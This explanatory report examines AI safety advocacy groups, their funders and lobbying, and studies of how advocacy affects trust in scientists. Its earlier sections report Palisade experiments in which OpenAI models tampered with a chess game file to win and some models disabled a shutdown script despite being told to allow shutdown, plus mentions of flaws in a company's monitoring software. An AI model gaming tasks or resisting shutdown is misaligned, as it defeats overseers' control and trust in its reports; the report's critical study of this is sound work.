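A staff member replied that expecting a result is different from deciding on it beforehand. Researchers who suspected that cigarettes cause cancer would want to show it, and outsiders could guess their findings, but good researchers would still report negative results and avoid overstating positive ones. The staff member also said the chess results had been hard to predict. OpenAI's o1-preview tampered with the game in the standard set-up, its successor o1 never did, and the later o3 did so more than o1-preview.

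The cigarette comparison is fair, but it has the advantage of hindsight, because everyone now knows those researchers were right. A better test is whether a group publishes results that don't help its case. Palisade has published at least one. Its dated list of work includes a February 2025 study with the research organisation RAND, which found that feeding a model biology texts was unlikely to make it a better laboratory assistant. (Other methods probably would, so the study wasn't entirely reassuring.)

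A second member of staff explained how Palisade finds ideas for experiments. The staff walk people through the argument that AI could take over, notice where their listeners stop believing it, and look for an experiment on current models that would illustrate that step. The experiment should make an impression on non-experts without misleading them. This person also admitted that most such research wouldn't change Palisade's own views. If an experiment in 2026 showed that models couldn't yet copy themselves to other computers, the staff would still expect them to manage it later.

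That is unusually candid for a fundraising appeal. It also means Palisade runs many of its experiments to persuade other people. They can still be informative, because a senator may not know whether current models can copy themselves. But the senator should also know that a failed experiment would hardly have reassured the people who ran it.

The critic then reviewed Palisade's earlier work and found mostly frightening stories about misuse, such as stripping the safeguards from Meta's models or cloning people's voices. The second member of staff largely agreed. They said Palisade had begun by making "scary demos" and testing hacking abilities, but was moving towards work relevant to its main argument about AI agents. They conceded that it had still spent a good deal of staff time in 2025 on a robotics project that probably wouldn't be relevant to that argument.

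Palisade Research's published list supports this account. Apart from a Commerce Department filing, it has seven items from 2023 and 2024, and only one of them, a trap for catching automated hackers, was mainly about AI systems acting on their own. In 2025, eight of the nine research items were about what AI agents can do or tend to do. The subject has clearly changed. It is harder to say whether the selection has changed, since an agent that breaks into a corporate network is frightening too. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents cheated on a security test and attacked Hugging Face, so Palisade had evidently picked a good question.

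### Was it cheating?

The critic's most detailed complaint was about the chess paper's use of the word "hack". For most people, hacking means getting into a system without permission, defeating its security or gaining an unfair advantage. Palisade's models had access to the files, met no security measures, and had been told to look around and to win. The critic imagined a man locked in a room whose door will open only if he beats a chess program, and argued that nobody would call him a cheat if he edited the game file and walked out.

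Palisade's staff answered that everyone, including the models, knows the rules of chess, and that most models given the same instructions did not tamper with the files. This is a reasonable point but inconclusive, because the other models may simply have missed that option. Two easy experiments would help. Palisade could tell the models not to cheat, which the staff said they might try. Someone in the discussion also offered to describe the set-up to ordinary people, without using the words "cheat" or "hack", and ask what they would call it.

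The shutdown study is stronger evidence because it largely avoids this problem. When a model disables a shutdown script after being told to allow the shutdown, its behaviour is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the task.

Some headlines about the chess study didn't reflect such doubts. Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* called the behaviour poor sportsmanship, and Morris's *Sore loser* (2025), in *Fortune*, said that AI "doesn't like to lose at chess". But Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* argued that there were more credible explanations. It also reported that *Time* had published its article before the study came out, so experts couldn't check the paper when the public first heard of it.

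Palisade is responsible for what it chooses to repeat, though not for every headline. Its appeal says that "OpenAI's o1 model" tried to win by hacking, but the study found this in o1-preview, and a staff member says that o1 itself never did it. This is probably shorthand, but it hides that the behaviour disappeared in the next version. The appeal also quotes Representative Scott Perry telling a House hearing that AI had sometimes chosen "to further its goals" over those of its programmers. A Palisade staff member was much more cautious, and thought that current models have developed long-term drives only a little, if at all, and that people are wrong to attribute such drives to them.

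Another commenter pointed out a practical danger in overselling such results. If campaigners present cheating at chess as the problem, a company can train its next model not to cheat at chess and announce that it has solved the problem.

### Groups with larger demands

The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It also does technical research. In 2024, for example, its researchers and others published a test of thousands of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers, along with a method for removing such knowledge from a model. Companies that oppose regulation can use the test as easily as anyone else.

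Its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, does the lobbying because American tax law limits how much a charity can lobby. The fund co-sponsored SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under the bill, developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and eventually hire outside auditors. The centre's research supported the claim that models might hold dangerous knowledge, but it could not show that $100 million was the right threshold or that audits would work. Opponents pointed out that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools. He said he would give up his stake.

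The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, has since called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades for their safety practices. In the first edition, in December 2024, seven outside experts graded six companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and Meta got an F. Using outside experts makes the grading more independent, although two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the pause letter.

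The choice of subjects probably matters more than the choice of examiners. The index includes "existential safety", roughly a company's plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people, and in the summer 2025 edition no company got more than a D for it. A company with a B (3 points) in five subjects and an F (0 points) in existential safety would average 2.5, between a B and a C. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off would drop that subject and give the company a B. The institute publishes the grades for each subject, so readers can make this adjustment themselves, but few people who see a C in a headline will do so.

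The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its first two decades on the mathematics of how a reliable AI system would reason. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it no longer expected technical work to solve the problem in time. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The institute wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and a small team there now studies how countries could check that others were complying, for instance by monitoring AI chips.

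MIRI's main case is an argument rather than an experiment, so MIRI's motives should matter less to a reader. Readers can look for a weak step in the book themselves, while readers of an experiment have to check the researchers' records or trust them much more, for example to have reported every trial.

### The courtroom argument

One defence of these groups compares public debate to a trial. Each lawyer is partisan and looks for evidence the other would rather leave out, but a judge who hears both may learn more than one who relies on a single investigator. On this view, Palisade only has to make an honest case for worrying, and somebody else can make the case against. This defence works only if both sides have comparable means and can examine the same AI models, and if the judge is competent.

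The Commerce Department's proposed rule came fairly close to such a trial. Three other interested groups filed comments in October 2024, alongside Palisade and MIRI:

| Organisation | What it wanted from the rule |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Fuller quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers and a register of AI chips |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Reports once a year instead of every quarter |
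| Center for Data Innovation | An approach that did not rely on computing thresholds |

Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, and MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) both supported strong requirements, and MIRI also wanted extra reports on significant surprises. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) and Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024) took the other side. Omaar was writing for a think tank that wants policy to make the most of data-driven innovation. Officials had written arguments from both sides on a precise question, but they never decided it, because Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025.

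Disputes about how AI models behave are further from the ideal. The side that opposes regulation has far more money. In December 2025 Palisade had enough to operate for about seven months, while the largest AI companies were spending billions. Yet hardly anyone seems to be paid to check alarming experiments sceptically, and much of the cross-examination of the chess study came from forum commenters. Cross-examination can still work. Volkov says that one critic, whose attack on a Palisade paper went viral, withdrew the claim after seeing the data.

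Palisade tests models that anyone can use and publishes its code and transcripts, so critics can repeat the experiments, at least until the developer withdraws the model. But developers know much more about their models than outsiders do. OpenAI may be able to explain why o1-preview tampered with the chess game and o1 did not, whereas Palisade and its critics can only guess.

The judge is the weakest part of the comparison with a court. WLRN reports that Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and a court would excuse a juror who had said that about the charge. Legislators considering a compulsory "kill switch" lack a basic fact that neither side has supplied, which is whether AI companies have practised shutting down their frontier models in an emergency. In Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026), Stephen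 Casper says he knows of no public evidence that they have. By August 2026, neither the kill switch bill nor the FRONTIER Act had come to a vote in committee.

Judges also generally refuse to discuss a case with one side alone. Palisade briefs officials privately, as company lobbyists do, and nobody present has the job of objecting. An official could easily improve this by inviting a sceptic to the same briefing. The courtroom argument is a good reason to let open partisans do research, but until such invitations are normal, it gives little reason to expect that someone else will catch their mistakes.

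### How much weight to give the results

A result isn't false just because the organisation that produced it openly wants to persuade. If Palisade's logs show a model disabling a shutdown script, the model disabled it, whatever Palisade hoped to find. The motive matters when a reader wants to know how common such behaviour is.

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a model misbehaves in 5% of possible test set-ups or in 20%. If researchers choose one set-up at random and the model misbehaves, the probability of the higher figure rises from 50% to 80%. Suppose instead that they try up to 30 set-ups and publish the first one that produces misbehaviour. They would succeed about 79% of the time if the true figure were 5%, and almost always if it were 20%, so their published result raises the probability of the higher figure only to about 56%. The misbehaviour is real in both cases, but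 finding it after a long search is only weak evidence of how often it happens.

Palisade Research accepts part of this, writing that current research on models' behaviour mostly produces "existence proofs", which show that something can happen under certain conditions. An existence proof can refute the claim that no model would ever resist being switched off, but it doesn't show how often a company's customers will see the problem. To judge that, a reader needs to know how many set-ups the researchers tried and how they chose them.

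Palisade's Misalignment Bounty paid people for examples of agents pursuing unintended goals. It received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine. That 3% doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because people sent in cases they hoped would win.

When a group tries to persuade people that AI is dangerous, its reassuring results are more convincing than its alarming ones, because they weaken its case. Palisade's staff, for example, report two findings that favour AI developers: none of the Anthropic Claude models they tested cheated at chess, and OpenAI's GPT-5 rarely resists being shut down when told not to resist.

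## Funders who pay for both evidence and advocacy

Palisade Research has a $1.68 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which was the largest funder of AI safety at the time and last updated the amount in August 2024. The grant was for general support, so Palisade could spend it on experiments with AI models or on briefings for members of Congress. A handful of philanthropists pay for much of the field in this way, supporting groups that measure AI systems, groups that campaign and groups that do both. AI companies and their investors also pay for research and politics, now on both sides of the argument about regulation.

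### The main philanthropic funders

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone and expected to pass $1 billion for the year. One billion dollars is about as much as it gave to all its causes in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It also pays for policy work. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, typically offered between $200,000 and $2 million a year for projects in policy, law and international coordination, among other subjects.

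The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is much smaller. It mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and was an early investor in Anthropic. At the end of 2025, it matched $1.6 million of donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). It offered Palisade Research a similar match of up to $1,133,000, and it gave Epoch AI $451,000 in October 2026. SFF therefore supports both MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Epoch AI, which makes no policy recommendations.

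The Future of Life Institute both campaigns and makes grants. In 2015 it used a donation from Elon Musk to start one of the first grant programmes for AI safety research. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, which made it far richer than most of the groups it might support. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, made six grants from one of its pooled funds in 2025, some for research and some to groups trying to influence AI policy in the United States and Europe.

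The table gives a sample of the grants. The figures for CSET and the Center for AI Safety come from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). The figure for RAND, a think tank, comes from *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* by Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The other two come from Epoch AI's *Funders* and from *Financial Transparency* by MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers.

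| Recipient | Amount from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, Georgetown University | $55 million for its launch in 2019, $42 million in 2021 | Policy research |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in late 2022 | Research and public statements |
| RAND | $5.5 million in April 2023 | Policy training and research |
| MATS | $15.5 million in two grants in 2025 | Training |
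| Epoch AI | $22.7 million in October 2026 | Data and forecasts |

### Who gave METR $71 million

On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. It publishes a list of supporters without the amounts they gave, so readers can't tell from the list who supplied the $71 million. The list includes the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR also thanks SFF and Longview but does not list Coefficient Giving. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, the conference organiser. The project raised about $38 million for METR and RAND, of which about $17 million went to METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

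METR accepts no money from AI companies, and it has become stricter about donations from their staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from AI company employees, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. The current rule, in METR's *Why donate?*, excludes any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

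These rules did not prevent a row in September 2026, after Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and named METR as a suitable one. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) noted that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and listed David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, among its critics. The most popular attack, a post by the Substack author Kevin Bass, drew nearly five million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises Bass's claims without checking them. Bass claimed that Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help to fund Coefficient Giving, which supports METR, which then reviews Anthropic favourably.

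Forbes put Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic at up to 0.8%, which would be worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said the shares hadn't gone to Coefficient Giving. The last step of Bass's argument is the weakest, because METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving as a supporter, though money from the same donors could reach METR through a pooled fund. METR also published the holes its own researcher found in Anthropic's monitoring software, so its reviews don't look like favours.

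A foundation that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well, even if nobody gets richer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it for money. This rule covers an evaluator's own finances and doesn't directly address shares held by its donors.

### Congressional fellows and RAND

People complained about this money before METR was well known. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Horizon fellows worked for the three senators leading on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. Another fellow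 went directly from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing advanced AI.

American law lets non-profits pay for government staff in this way, and other groups do it too. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder wants particular policies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias and misinformation, and that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Open Philanthropy had links to both companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic in 2021.

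Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that it had taken no active part in choosing or placing fellows. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the rich companies that build them and spare everyone else. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy and didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. However, Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy said the programme valued ideological diversity. People can be interested in a risk without thinking it is high, but the wording probably didn't attract many who couldn't take the subject seriously.

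The argument that all this was about profit is weak. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners", and he would be unlikely to oppose a scheme meant to enrich his own company. The concern about influence is more serious. An aide who helps to write a bill can have more influence than someone who writes a think tank report, and people outside the senator's office may not know who pays the aide. Fortune (2023) overstated the problem by calling the influence covert, since Politico got many of its facts from Horizon's website, but the chain of funding was hard to follow without a reporter's help.

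RAND's case was more awkward. Besides the grant in the table, it received $10 million in May 2023 for biosecurity work. Its president, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants as he saw fit, and in September he joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic. In April, a RAND scientist named Jeff Alstott had emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, saying he had already shown it to about 40 congressional staff. He wrote that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said the draft wasn't final and that its rules stop funders from influencing its analysis. The public couldn't see what Alstott was advocating, as the staff who read the plan could, and this mattered more because RAND had a reputation for neutral analysis.

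That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, which introduced reporting duties for developers (DailyAI, *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order*, 2023). In October, Matheny had told an internal meeting that RAND's work had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" (Washington Examiner, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

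The fellowships have probably had a longer effect. Placements last one or two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. But Founders Pledge, which advises donors, writes in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service.

### Money from companies and investors

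AI companies employ their own researchers and also support outside research. In March 2026, OpenAI gave MATS about $120,000 worth of access to its products. Epoch AI has done work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and built FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models, with funding from OpenAI. Companies also pay for lobbying. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and Meta about $24 million, though Meta's total covers every issue it lobbied on.

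Since 2025, the industry has spent much more visibly on elections, mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the biggest donors. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Meta announced $65 million for its own groups in state elections.

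A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the autumn, half of it from the company, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic forbids the group to spend the company's money on elections. This condition achieves less than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Amodei personally gave the network another $1 million. Anthropic therefore pays for advocacy of stricter rules while giving free computing credit to METR, whose evidence may influence those rules.

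The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety and was running for Congress. In the Democratic primary in June 2026, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In November, the candidate Leading the Future spent the most on in a competitive race, a Republican in South Carolina, also lost. Stan puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. These results don't suggest that either side can buy an election, and supporters of regulation sometimes outspend its opponents, as they did in the Bores race.

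Leading the Future planned advertisements about the economy and immigration, even if they didn't mention AI. Advertisements that omit the issue are an unusual form of issue advocacy. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, and that a watchdog alleges this breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

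### Charities, sister organisations and foundations

Philanthropists cannot pay for politics this freely without losing tax advantages. Most American research groups, including METR and Epoch, are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity must stay out of election campaigns entirely, and lobbying can't be a substantial part of its work.

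Because "substantial" is vague, a charity can choose a numerical limit on its lobbying instead. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on charitable purposes each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million. A charity that spends $4 million a year on these purposes could therefore spend up to $350,000 on lobbying, including no more than a quarter of that limit on urging the public to contact legislators.

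The law defines lobbying narrowly, as an attempt to influence specific legislation. Comments on an agency's proposed rule, like those that METR and Palisade sent to the Commerce Department, don't count. Testimony that a congressional committee has requested in writing doesn't count either. A study can take a side on a bill without counting as lobbying if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion and doesn't urge them to contact legislators. A charity can therefore be an issue advocate in Pielke's sense without lobbying, so its tax status is no evidence that it is an honest broker.

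A group that wants to lobby more can set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), as the Center for AI Safety did with its Action Fund. The sister organisation may lobby without limit for its cause and take some part in elections, as long as that isn't its main activity. Its donors can't deduct their gifts, and it generally doesn't have to name them publicly. Barnes points out that some grantmakers can support only or mainly 501(c)(3) charities, so individual donors may do more good by giving to 501(c)(4) organisations.

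Private foundations such as Good Ventures face stricter rules. They pay a tax on any money they spend on lobbying, and they may not earmark a grant for it. But they may give general support to a charity that lobbies, or support a project that includes some lobbying, as long as their grant to the project is no larger than its non-lobbying budget. If a project costs $500,000 and $50,000 of that is for lobbying, a foundation could give up to $450,000, and somebody else would have to pay for the lobbying.

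### Results, questions and people

Shared funding could matter because funders alter results, influence which questions researchers ask, or select people who already agree with them. The evidence for each possibility is very different.

There is little evidence that philanthropists have altered results in AI safety. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the links between AI companies, charities connected to effective altruism and the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which include METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". His argument is about whether the public can regard such evaluators as independent, and he identifies no finding that a funder changed. He also mentions medicine, where a large review found that manufacturer-sponsored trials reported favourable results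 more often than other trials. That is a good reason for suspicion, although a drug company has a much more direct interest in a trial than a foundation has in a test of AI.

Some results also went against the funders' fears, such as METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Bak-Coleman counts among groups with effective altruist money, published the sceptics' very low estimates of the risk.

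The most specific complaint about pressure on researchers concerns a company, OpenAI. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025 and now works at METR, wrote in a parting message that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm, WIRED reported that December. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous. The complaint comes from one departing employee, though he saw the work firsthand.

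Funders influence which questions get studied. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio paid Epoch to track AI models for biology. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* repeats a forum writer's count that 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants Open Philanthropy had recorded for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. The count covers only recorded grants and depends on how one person classified them. If it is roughly right, this spending may help explain why researchers know much more about what AI models can do than about which policies work.

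Funders often leave the choice of questions to the recipient, though. Of the $47.8 million that Epoch lists from Coefficient Giving since 2022, only about $3.4 million was for a named purpose. Epoch promises to keep editorial control, whoever pays. It would still find it hard to offend Coefficient Giving, which supplied about 96% of the donations whose amounts Epoch lists.

The evidence is strongest for the selection of people. Open Philanthropy, for example, said of its gift to RAND that it had been impressed by Matheny's earlier work, and it left the spending to him. Training programmes select people earlier in their careers. Coefficient Giving reports in its 2025 letter that MATS accepts 4% to 7% of applicants and that over 80% of its former trainees now work full-time in AI safety and security. People then move around the same small group of employers. Bak-Coleman gives the example of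 Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI, CSET and Longview and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute before starting Guidelight, a member of the evaluators' forum.

Much of this would happen without any funder's encouragement, since people who worry about AI are more likely to want to study it. Selection is also imperfect. In 2025, three researchers left Epoch to found Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, a goal that a cautious philanthropist would be unlikely to support. But someone who considers AI catastrophe a fantasy is unlikely to apply to MATS, and would have few places to seek a grant to make that case.

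### When a second warning adds nothing

Selection matters because decision-makers often count how many experts agree. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain AI risk is real, or odds of 1 to 4. A research group would warn about it 80% of the time if the risk were real and 40% of the time if it weren't, so a warning from the group doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. If a second group with the same record independently gives the same warning, the odds double again to 4 to 4, or 50%.

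Now suppose one funder supports both groups and chooses only people who see AI in the same way, so the second group would always repeat the first. After the first warning, the minister would hear the second whether or not the risk was real, so the probability stays at 33%, even if everyone involved is honest.

Real groups fall in between. If the second group repeats the first group's conclusion half the time and otherwise judges for itself, it will repeat a warning 90% of the time when the risk is real and 70% of the time when it isn't. Two warnings then imply a 39% probability that the risk is real.

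| How the second group forms its opinion | Both groups warn | Only the first group warns |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 50% | 14% |
| Repeats the first half of the time | 39% | 14% |
| Always repeats the first | 33% | Cannot happen |

In the last column, if the second group disagrees with the first, its opinion counts as much as an outsider's, because it can disagree only when it has judged for itself.

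The same applies to reassurance. If two economists both consult for AI companies and both dismiss a danger, their agreement may count for little more than one opinion. In either case, the minister could ask what work the second group did independently. A new experiment with its own activity logs adds more than another opinion, because two teams with the same funder and the same view of AI can still get different results when they test the same model.

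## What advocacy does to trust in researchers

A minister may discount a second warning from researchers who share a funder, and may also discount a researcher who campaigns. The British climate scientist Tamsin Edwards wrote that "advocacy by climate scientists has damaged trust in the science", as Alvarez notes in *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, thinks silence has a drawback too, because people will guess at the values of scientists who don't explain them. Both claims are about how audiences react, which researchers have tested, mostly on Americans reading about climate change or COVID-19.

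### Trust and trustworthiness

A researcher's trustworthiness depends on competence, honesty and careful methods, and an audience's trust may not match it. If Ruth, the invented researcher who found 24 hidden mistakes in 200 tasks, misleads a parliamentary committee and nobody finds out, its members will go on trusting her when they shouldn't. If she instead campaigns openly for licensing and reports all her numbers, she deserves as much trust as before, but some members may stop believing her.

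According to *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science*, the share of conservative Republicans who saw scientists as liberal rose from 28% in 2009 to 42% in 2014. Yet a study of psychology, a mostly liberal field, found that results with a liberal slant were as likely to replicate as results with a conservative one. Trusting the liberal papers less because of their slant would have been a mistake.

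Losing trust in an advocate can also be reasonable. A senator can reasonably discount an auditor's call for mandatory audits, but she would be wrong to doubt the auditor's count of faults in a log that anyone can check.

An advocate's colleagues may lose credibility too, even if they said nothing. *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, also distinguishes credibility with the public from credibility among scientists, who may doubt that a campaigner can still produce objective work. The main experiments measured the public's reactions, so they can't show how advocacy affects a researcher's standing among colleagues.

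### Adding a recommendation to a finding

In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed 1,235 Americans a biography of an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and each saw one of six Facebook posts in which he promoted an interview about climate change. In the most neutral post, he reported recent evidence, such as the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, as an honest broker would, called for action without saying what kind, or argued for specific policies, such as cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants.

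The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, written by a member of the team, reports that neither Wilson's credibility nor that of scientists in general fell noticeably in most versions, including the one about coal. Wilson lost credibility only when he argued for more nuclear power plants, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* reports that this loss was slight. Conservatives found him less credible than other readers did whether or not he advocated anything, so keeping quiet about policy would not have won their trust.

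Kotcher's team concluded in its 2017 study that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate, as Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to treat them as "a green light" to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

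His caution seems right, because the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of trust. About 206 people read each post, so a comparison of two posts would reliably detect only differences in ratings of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. Participants also read a short post about an interview, not the interview itself, and they rated all six posts as more scientific than political.

Some of the same researchers then tested whether the choice of policy matters more than the act of recommending one. In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues gave 2,453 Americans an extract from a newspaper article in which Wilson warned about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some people read only the warning, while others also read a proposal for either an uncontroversial or a controversial law. The table shows how each proposal changed Wilson's average credibility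 on an eight-point scale, using figures from their 2019 *Correction*.

| Subject of the warning | Uncontroversial proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.30 | −0.01 |

Only four of these changes are statistically significant at the 5% level: the drop for flu, both rises for severe weather and the rise of 0.30 for climate change. The controversial flu law would have required every American to get a flu shot each year, while the one on severe weather would have restricted building on the coast. Beall and colleagues suggest that compulsory vaccination felt more personal, since most people don't own property by the sea.

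Readers noticed that Wilson wanted to persuade them whenever he proposed a law, but those who thought so did not trust him less. Readers trusted him more if they thought he wanted to serve the public, and less if they thought he was promoting himself. These are only correlations, because the experiment assigned people to proposals, not to beliefs about Wilson's motives.

Agley, Xiao and colleagues isolated the recommendation more cleanly in *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* (September 2022). They showed 1,526 Americans a social media post about a real study that found face masks could reduce the spread of COVID-19. Half of them also read the study's recommendation that everyone in the United States should start wearing masks immediately. The trial could detect effects about half the size of those Kotcher's could detect, and the recommendation made no detectable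 difference to trust overall. It may have raised liberals' trust in the post's author and lowered conservatives', but the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.04) and Agley and colleagues don't treat it as definitive. By then, most Americans had heard so much advice about masks that they probably learned little about a scientist from one more recommendation.

### Taking a side in an election

Support for a candidate has a much larger effect. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang told half of his participants about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). He analysed the answers of 3,885 Americans who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

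News of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and their trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust in its knowledge rose by only 0.11, and their trust in its impartiality barely changed. Zhang then offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Of the Trump supporters who hadn't heard about the endorsement, 37% asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had. The endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

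Other scientists also lost some trust. Trump supporters' belief that American scientists were well informed fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and their belief that scientists were unbiased fell by 0.16. These losses are about 15% and 25% as large as the journal's own. Kotcher's experiment would probably have missed losses of this size, so its reassuring result about scientists in general is weaker evidence than it seems. But Zhang warns that people may see *Nature* as representing all of science, and a less famous organisation would probably do its colleagues less harm.

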